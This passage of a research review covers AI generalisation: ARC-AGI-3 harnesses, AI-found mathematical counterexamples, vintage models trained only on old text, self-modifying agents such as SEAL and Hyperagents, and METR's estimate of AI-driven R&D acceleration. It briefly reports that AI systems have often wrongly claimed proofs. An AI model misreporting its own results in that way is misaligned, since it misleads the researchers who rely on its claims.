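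Requiring a program raised the score in only one of the four comparisons, by 4 points, and lowered it by nearly 8 points in another. The version with checking always scored highest, but sometimes by less than a point, and it used about two to three times as many resources as the written account. Using a better model with more time to think made a larger difference, raising the average score over the four versions from 34% for GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort.

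Programs look more important in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its harness has the model write a program that predicts the result of each action. The harness checks the program against the history, uses it to search for a plan, and stops following the plan as soon as a prediction fails. Zeng and colleagues tested the harness with one part removed at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest public games.

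| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The version that did not stop at the first sign of an error lost the most. In ls20, it assumed that refuelling stations worked more than once. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that something was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Planning also matters, even when a system knows the rules. On a later level, a version without the planning tools took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system, even though its program had correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves.

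The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Rodionov's agent with the written account could still write short programs when it needed them, and Zeng and colleagues used only the longest games, where a precise record is probably more useful. No single component explains the scores in either study. A strong model that keeps what it has learned does well in several harnesses, while weaker models gain more from being made to check and plan.

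### What success at the games shows

A system can win some levels without understanding them. In a 2025 trial competition, the winning entry scored 12.58% mainly by learning which actions changed the screen and exploring those. GPT-6 Astra played differently, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which left little room for trial and error.

ARC Prize also saw Astra build compact symbolic models of the games, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. Rules that a model uses to predict what will happen next are easier to test than its account of how it works, which can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it used the school method of addition. In one game, Schema's final program reproduced 99.6% of the recorded moves, and a system that had learned only which moves tend to succeed couldn't have written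 that program.

This is good evidence of principle transfer, because the system finds a rule in an early level and applies it in later levels that look different and combine it with other rules. It is also evidence that the system can work out a rule it wasn't told, which a base-9 test can't show because the tester states the rule.

It is less clear how new the games were to the models. The hidden games weren't public, so Astra could hardly have memorised them. But from March, every developer knew what kind of test to expect and could have trained its models on thousands of similar games. That would make the games familiar in Chollet's sense, because the developer would have prepared the system for them. The Foundation tries to exclude systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 from its official results, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI trained GPT-6 on.

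DiG-bench, which appeared in August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules. In one, the player proposes strings of characters to find out which ones satisfy a secret condition, then has to classify new strings. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. In a basic harness, it won 11 at medium effort and 19 at maximum. With Schema, it won all 21 at maximum effort. Astra can therefore discover rules outside coloured grids, although this may depend on a lot of thinking.

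These systems are also efficient in a narrower sense than the scores suggest. Astra needs less experience of a new game than most people do, but it costs far more and starts with knowledge from an enormous amount of training. Its run with the Provider Adapter cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

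### The December results and ARC-AGI-4

The annual competition limits computing much more strictly and allows no internet access. For ARC-AGI-3, programs get nine hours on a single graphics processor. Faisal reports the results that the Foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with the previous year's best of 24.03%. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but nobody won its $700,000 Grand Prize. Because the winning programs are open source, researchers can examine their inner workings in a way that they can't with GPT-6.

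The competition also shows how much depends on the system around a model. Banwait and Frieder both used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under these limits for ARC-AGI-3. Banwait scored 16.53 on the hidden games, and Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The comparison isn't exact, because Frieder also compressed the model and gave it further RL for one of the selected entries. Frieder's agents used short series of actions to test guesses about a game, and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder concludes that the result came from a combination of many choices, and that no single component was decisive.

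The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. The rules in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, such as movement, rotation, matching and limited energy. A system can discover these rules without inventing a new concept, so even a perfect score would not show whether it could invent one.

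## What do new proofs and models trained only on old texts show?

The ARC-AGI-3 games did not settle whether a system can come up with a new idea. Researchers can test this with questions whose full answers could not have been in the training data. They can give a model a problem nobody has solved, or train a model only on text from before a certain date and then test it on a later discovery or skill.

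### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. From a point in the middle of a large grid, 12 moves cover a distance of 5, including 3 steps across and 4 up, or 5 steps straight along a row. If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, each of these distances becomes one unit. In larger grids, Erdős could use distances that allow many more moves, so the number of pairs grows like $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$, where $c$ is a constant. The exponent is above 1 but falls towards 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same would happen with any arrangement.

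An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. It found arrangements of $n$ points, for arbitrarily large $n$, with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a simplified proof. In that version $\varepsilon$ is only about $6\times10^{-38}$, but it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

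The proof generalises Erdős's grid. If the complex number $a+bi$ stands for the point $(a,b)$, adding $\tfrac35+\tfrac45i$ moves a point by one unit, because $(3/5)^2+(4/5)^2=1$. More numbers like this give more pairs of points one unit apart. Erdős in effect found more of them by using more primes within a single number system. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used number systems of increasing degree, a measure of their complexity. As the degree rises, each chosen prime splits into more factors, which combine to produce enough numbers of size one to give more pairs than the grid. This works only if certain other quantities don't grow too fast, and a 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides suitable systems.

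Most of these ingredients had already been published. Other mathematicians had used such sequences of number systems to construct codes and pack spheres. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

However, the obvious way to combine the ingredients doesn't work. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural generalisation is to choose one other number system and take more and more points from it. Every system gives Erdős's old result again, so there was no apparent reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea daunting and made no progress. In the OMEGA experiments,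 small models usually failed when a familiar method stopped working and they needed another, but OpenAI's model overcame an obstacle of this kind on this problem.

W. T. Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$ to finish the proof, the difficulty is roughly $2^k+t$, because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. This measure is similar to Chollet's generalisation difficulty, but it uses expert knowledge in place of practice cases.

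Gowers thinks a few hints would take an expert much of the way to this proof: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing degree. Even the first hint was valuable, because Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Guth and Katz's earlier solution of a related problem introduced surprising new tools, and Gowers guesses that an expert would need many more hints to find it. But Gowers also expected AI to soon solve problems that would be harder to dismiss as easier than they looked.

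The nine disagree somewhat about how original the proof is. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and credits it with "original ingenious ideas". Most of that reasoning consists of attempts to construct a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

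Pattern reuse is a poor explanation for the proof as a whole, because the model had to apply methods from number theory to a geometry problem that looks quite different, and get every step right. The proof is strong evidence of principle transfer, even if the principles were old. Persistence and broad knowledge may still account for much of the model's success.

### A formula and some record-breaking curves

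The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends different points to different places as long as they are close enough together. The conjecture was that the map then also does this for points that are far apart.

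On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer. The map sends $(x,y,z)$ to the three numbers

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
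\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ all go to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone can confirm this by putting in the numbers.

It is much harder to see how anyone could have found the formula. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, points out that the determinant could have had terms of degree up to 18. About 1,300 coefficients therefore had to cancel out, but a polynomial of the relevant degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

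Mathematicians have since found a more natural explanation, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, the linear factor of $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ can be $t-1$, $t-2$ or $t-3$, each with a different quadratic, so three different inputs give the same product. As long as the two factors share no root, a small change to the product leaves it clear which root belongs to the linear factor, so inputs that are close together give different products. The remaining step is to turn this into a map from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself. Tao shows that this works but has no fully satisfactory geometrical explanation of why.

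This explanation came after the formula, so we can't tell from it how Fable helped to find the formula. Fable might have used the idea about factors, or it might have adjusted promising formulas until one worked. The counterexample is good evidence against recall and blind search. But it is weaker evidence of which principle the model applied than the unit distance proof is, because it is harder to work out how a result was found from a formula than from a long written argument. The counterexample also doesn't settle the two-dimensional version of the conjecture.

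An AI can break a mathematical record without using a new method. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+Ax+B$, where $A$ and $B$ are fractions or whole numbers. Its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are also fractions or whole numbers. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI asked for a curve of rank at least 30, one more than the record at the time, hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to find one. Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found such a curve and then, in August 2026, one of rank at least 31.

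Claude could not have copied these curves from its training data, because they broke the record. But a curve, like the Jacobian formula, doesn't show how anyone found it, so we can't tell from the record alone whether Epoch AI's hope came true. To find out whether a model had a new idea, a tester has to compare both its method and its answer with earlier work.

Published successes also don't show how often models fail. Daniel Litt, in the paper by Alon and colleagues, notes that the best autonomous results have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, of which it solved some. Wood adds that the unit distance result doesn't show the many times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. One correct proof shows that a model can do something, but to measure how reliably it does so, developers would have to choose a list of problems in advance and publish every attempt.

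### Models from before computers

With models trained only on old texts, researchers can ask as many questions with known answers as they like. Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is not a reliable substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that later knowledge still affects the model's answers, especially when the link to the question is indirect. Researchers therefore train these "vintage" models from scratch.

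One of the largest vintage models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. Others include Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913.

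Levine and colleagues tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They showed pairs of vintage and modern models a few Python functions in the prompt, then asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but larger vintage models did slightly better. All the vintage models' correct programs were either single lines or slight changes to an example from the prompt.

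In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f*. The model had to write the decoding function, which it did by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the model had 100 attempts and might have found the right change by varying the example. A code whose inverse required a different program would be a better test.

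A vintage model can learn much more about programming from further training. *talkie-1930-coder*, a version of talkie fine-tuned on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software, fixed an average of 4.48% of 446 real software problems. This shows that talkie can learn a modern skill, but because the fine-tuning had already introduced it to programming, it doesn't show that talkie could have worked out such a skill from old texts.

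### How old text lets in new facts

Vintage models can still be contaminated by later text, although Levine and colleagues describe them as "contamination-free by construction". The training text for talkie should end in 1930, but the model learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old documents can have the wrong date attached, or include a modern introduction or footnote. The researchers filtered the text for anachronisms, but the filter missed some.

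In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and tested several vintage models on events between 1700 and 2025. They described each event and asked what it was and when it happened. The table shows how often each model gave correct information beyond what was in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
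|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column are only partial evidence against leaks. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no sign of leaked facts, but it recalls almost nothing even about events its training text could have covered. The test is more informative for talkie, which recalls about half of those earlier events. Even so, a single physics article from after the cutoff could spoil a test of scientific discovery without affecting the answers to questions about wars and elections.

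Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in long-running series. The library catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

Modern knowledge can also enter when developers turn a vintage model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this affects talkie's behaviour. After RL, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, building its training answers from old documents and allowing only words from the source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". They still used Claude to write the first 1,000 instructions.

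### Too little text, and badly copied

Talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than a twentieth of the amount used to train Olmo 3. The text is also of poor quality because software had to read most of it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

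Vintage models may also do badly because tests use unfamiliar language. Luo and colleagues took questions about how everyday situations continue and had a model rewrite them in an older style, so that cookies might become biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between talkie and its modern twin shrank by about half. A vintage model's failure on a modern test is therefore weak evidence that it can't generalise.

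### Could a model discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He would regard success as a sign of AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more broadly whether AI can rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

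General relativity is a demanding test. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to find the theory by looking for patterns and had to leap to a new hypothesis, and that language models have no mechanism for making such a leap. The unit distance proof doesn't settle whether they can, because a model can check each step of a mathematical proof by logic, whereas a new physical theory has to go beyond what anyone can deduce from the existing evidence.

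Current vintage models are too weak for their failure to mean much. On the harder part of a school science test (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI), TypewriterLM's base model scored 27.9% and talkie's scored 35.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text. Both models also learned mainly from English text, while Einstein and many other leading physicists of the time published in German.

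A success would also be difficult to interpret, partly because later text can leak into the training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a model that its developer planned to train for scientific discovery, states that the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900. The testers also know the answer and can reveal part of it in their questions. For example, asking the model to compare gravity with acceleration gives away one of Einstein's central ideas, which is a valuable hint in Gowers's terms. Testers should therefore fix their questions in advance and count the hints in them.

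The cut-off date also determines how much is left to discover. Einstein published special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, in 1905. But Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz had already proposed that moving objects shorten in their direction of travel, to explain why an 1887 experiment had failed to detect the ether, a substance thought to carry light. A model trained on physics up to 1904 could repeat Lorentz's proposal without having discovered anything. To match Einstein, it would also have to infer that physics doesn't need the ether.

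## What counts as self-modification, and how can it be tested?

The vintage model talkie learned to fix a few real software problems after further training on records of AI agents at work. The training permanently changed its weights, but this wasn't self-modification because people, not the model, chose the records and ran the training.

Self-modification has to change how a system handles or learns later tasks, which can be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, the system only has to handle later tasks differently. On the strict reading, it also has to get better at learning new tasks or at making further improvements. A system that just saves solved sums to copy from satisfies only the loose reading, while the learner that needed fewer examples for base 7 than its unchanged copy satisfies both.

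### Four things that can change

| What changes | How long the change lasts | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Until someone deletes them | Yes, if the system includes the harness | Only if the notes help it learn new kinds of task |
| Weights | As long as that copy of the model is in use | Yes, if the model chose or wrote what it trained on | Only if it then learns better |
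| The agent's own code | As long as the system keeps the new version | Yes | Only if the agent gets better at making changes |
| The training of a successor | For the life of the successor | Only if the two models count as one system | Only if they do, and the successor is also better at improving models |

Notes count as self-modification only if they outlast the task they came from. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when the harness kept its reasoning between moves. That reasoning is only working memory if the harness deletes it at the end of a game, but the system has changed if the next game starts with it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as a software agent that alters its own tools while it works. By the same test, it modifies itself in the loose sense if it keeps the altered tools for the next problem.

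Whether a change to a model's weights counts as self-modification depends partly on who chooses what the model learns from. A model that writes its own practice problems and then trains on them plays a real part in the change, even if a person starts the program.

A model that helps train a successor doesn't change; a different model benefits. If the versions of Claude or GPT count as a single system, as people often speak of them, because each helped make the next, then the people who designed and approved the training arguably belong to that system too.

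### Better at a task, or better at improving?

Suppose an agent spends a week rewriting its own code, and its score on a set of programming tasks rises from 30% to 50%. This looks like self-improvement, but there are at least four less interesting explanations, and each needs its own control:

- *Equal computing budget.* The new version might consult its language model ten times for each task, while the old version did so once. Give the old version ten attempts and a way to choose between them. If it scores 49%, nearly all the gain came from extra computing.
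- *A frozen improver.* Repeat the week with a copy that can change how it solves tasks but not how it comes up with changes. If this copy also reaches 50%, the agent found better code without getting any better at finding it.
- *Hidden tasks.* Test the agent on tasks that played no part in the week's work. If it scores 32%, it mostly fitted its code to the tasks it practised on.
- *A new domain.* Set the original improver and the improved one to work on something unrelated, such as building an agent that marks essays. If the improved one does no better, it learned about programming rather than about improvement.

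The last control matters most when the agent's job is to write code. An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting its own code, so practice at the task is hard to tell apart from practice at improving itself.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, turn the comparison between improvers into a number:

$$\text{imp@}k = s(A^{*}) - s(A)$$

Here $A$ is the agent that the improver starts with, $A^{*}$ is the best of up to $k$ new agents it produces, and $s$ is the score on hidden tasks. The best agent is chosen using a separate set of validation tasks, so that luck on the hidden tasks can't inflate the result. The improver stays fixed. If it raises an agent's score from 0.2 to 0.5 in 50 attempts, its imp@50 is 0.3. An agent that scores 0.9 on its own tasks can still have an imp@50 of zero when used as an improver.

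### Saved records and saved principles

An agent with a memory can copy from its past attempts or work out general lessons from them. *Principles That Guide, Actions That Inform* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tests a memory called SAGA that supports both. SAGA keeps a full record of each attempt. A language model then condenses the records in stages, first into a short summary of each attempt, then into procedures shared by several similar attempts, and finally into principles. Each principle gives a condition, its effect, the mechanism behind it and any exceptions.

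Their main test used 175 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does simple science, such as mixing pigments. The agent collected experience in memory from separate training tasks over several rounds. The researchers froze the memory before each test and never added test attempts to it. They then varied what the agent received from memory.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.8-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
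|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.4 | 25.0 |
| Full records of past attempts | 63.7 | 54.8 |
| Summaries and procedures | 64.5 | 55.0 |
| Summaries, procedures and principles as written | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| The same, with principles adapted to the task | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| The same, with checks on each action | 67.0 | 56.2 |

Full records alone produced 15.3 of the 18.6 points that Qwen3.8-Max gained, and 29.8 of the 31.2 that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained. An agent can use a record by repeating the steps that worked, so most of the improvement is consistent with pattern reuse. Adding principles as written slightly lowered both scores. The principles helped only after a language model had dropped the irrelevant ones and rewritten the rest as instructions for the current task.

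Even with the action checks, adding principles improved on summaries and procedures by only 2.5 points for one model and 1.2 for the other. With 175 tasks, these gains may be due to chance. A separate analysis with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives the pattern some support, since principles as written significantly lowered its results and adapted principles significantly raised them. But more than 80% of its attempts scored zero, so its results are a poor guide to how stronger models use principles.

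It is also unclear whether the useful principles were true or were learned from experience. Ye and colleagues could check a piece of knowledge by running training tasks with and without it and comparing the results, but they did not do this for every batch. The language model that wrote the principles had also learned plenty of science in pretraining. If it wrote that a metal spoon conducts electricity, that might have come from pretraining rather than from the attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two sources.

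One way to test whether the agent needed experience from earlier attempts would be to have the same model write principles for ScienceWorld without seeing any attempts. If the agent did equally well with those principles, it didn't need the experience. A simulation with altered laws, in which wood conducts and metal doesn't, would be a stronger test because, as with base-9 sums, the model couldn't rely on familiar answers from its training.

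The researchers tested transfer in ALFWorld, a simulated household, by leaving two of its six types of task out of the agent's experience. Across all 134 games, Qwen3.8-Max succeeded in 133 (99.3%) with memory and 129 (96.3%) without. On the two held-out types, however, it succeeded in every game without memory and failed one with it. The test was too easy for this model to show any benefit from transfer.

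SAGA therefore modifies itself in the loose sense, mostly by keeping records. The results don't show that an agent with a full memory learns a new kind of task faster than one that starts afresh. In another part of the study, a smaller model's ScienceWorld score rose from 9.6 to 66.9 after training, but this was closer to teaching than to self-modification, because Qwen3.8-Max had prepared the summaries, procedures and principles in the training data.

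### A model that writes its own training data

Notes don't change a model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents a method called SEAL, in which a model directs changes to its own weights by writing a "self-edit", which consists of text to train on and, optionally, training settings. Given a passage about a bridge, for example, it might write separate statements about the bridge's length, builder and opening year.

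SEAL works in a loop:

1. The model writes several possible self-edits.
2. The program applies each one by training the model on it.
3. It tests the result on a task, such as answering questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. RL rewards the self-edits that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more like them.

The researchers used questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test, but withheld the passages. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's self-edits also worked better than training text written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which suggests that not every competent restatement of the passage would have worked as well. The model may have learned which kinds of text were useful for its own training.

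Training on one passage adds facts, which makes the model better at questions about that passage. RL changes how the model writes its next self-edit, which makes it better at learning from passages it hasn't read. The second change satisfies the strict reading, though only for the kind of learning that RL rewarded. To test for transfer, researchers could train a model this way on passages and check whether it writes better self-edits for an unrelated task.

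The model also controls only a small part of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rebuilds the harness. In SEAL, a self-edit can only supply data and settings to a training method that the model can't change.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody has found a practical way to produce such proofs for real programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use as their starting point, relies on trial and error instead. It begins with a single coding agent, which produces altered versions of itself. The system tests these on programming tasks and keeps the successful ones in an archive. Any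 version in the archive can be modified further, so the search can continue when changes to one version bring no improvement.

After 80 rounds of the search, the agent's score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search hadn't used most of the benchmark's tasks, so the agent hadn't just fitted its code to the tasks it practised on. But the score can't show whether the agent had become better at improving itself or only better at programming. The agent also couldn't edit one important step, in which a procedure written by people analysed earlier results and determined what to change.

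Some successors give more weight to how an agent's descendants perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of "metaproductivity" for each clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. A mediocre programmer can therefore score higher than a good one if its descendants do better.

*Hyperagents* describes a system that can change how it improves itself. A task agent does the job and a meta agent edits the code. Both belong to one program, and the meta agent can rewrite all of it, including its own instructions. The underlying language model stays frozen. In the main experiments, people also fixed the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents.

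Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first ran the system for 100 rounds on two jobs at once. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and write reward functions, the formulas that define which movements count as success for a simulated four-legged robot during RL. The practice task was to make the robot walk forwards. The hidden task was to make it raise its body as high as possible. Jumping works best for this, so a formula saved from the walking task would fail. The table gives median scores on hidden tasks over five runs.

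| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagent with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The version with a frozen meta agent did significantly worse on both jobs, so the gains depended on changes to the improver. However, the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significantly worse than the hyperagent. The hyperagent clearly made the human engineering unnecessary.

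To test transfer, the researchers took agents from these runs and applied them to marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task not used in their development. They carried over the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, and kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds.

| Carried over from the earlier jobs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
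| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The meta agent accounts for almost all of the benefit. This is good evidence of self-modification in the strict sense, because the meta agent got better at improving other agents, and that ability still worked in a new field. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of zero on the same task.

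The rewritten code gives some idea of what the meta agents had learned. They had built a tool for tracking scores across versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. Both help an agent keep track of what worked, which is useful for any task. In one saved note, a meta agent recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced, and it proposed combining them.

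But the starting score of zero may make the effect look larger than it is. The original agent scored zero at marking because it did not put its answers in the required format, not because the language model could not mark. A meta agent that had learned to spot and fix this kind of fault would raise the score a lot at once. Given more time and an editable meta agent, a system that started from scratch caught up. After 200 rounds it scored 0.610, compared with 0.640 for one that started with the transferred agents, and the difference was not significant.

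A harder test starts with an agent that already does the job properly. A transferred meta agent was given an existing marking program, ProofAutoGrader, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The system can therefore improve a working program, at least slightly. Attributing the four-point gain to the meta agent's earlier experience would require testing the original meta agent on the same program.

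The budget control is also only partial, because every version had the same number of rounds but some rounds can use more computing than others. The starting agent answered each question with a single call to the language model, while later agents went through several stages with checklists and decision rules. A stricter comparison would also fix the amount of computing per answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-improvement that keeps accelerating.

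### AI that helps to build its successors

Hyperagents improve the code around a frozen model. AI companies use their models to help make better models, and often call this recursive self-improvement. Two of these companies have reported very different effects on how fast they work.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and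 October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The difference between developers might be because Anthropic's figures for earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

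METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They think other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it describes the important redactions in general terms. METR also says that much of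 the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed much, apart from one jump. Much of the case for acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

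Code output can grow faster than research progress. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa concludes that, under standard economic assumptions and if each line is as good as before, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the use of agents, researchers' activity and the results, and within the results it counts lines of code separately from experiments and capability scores.

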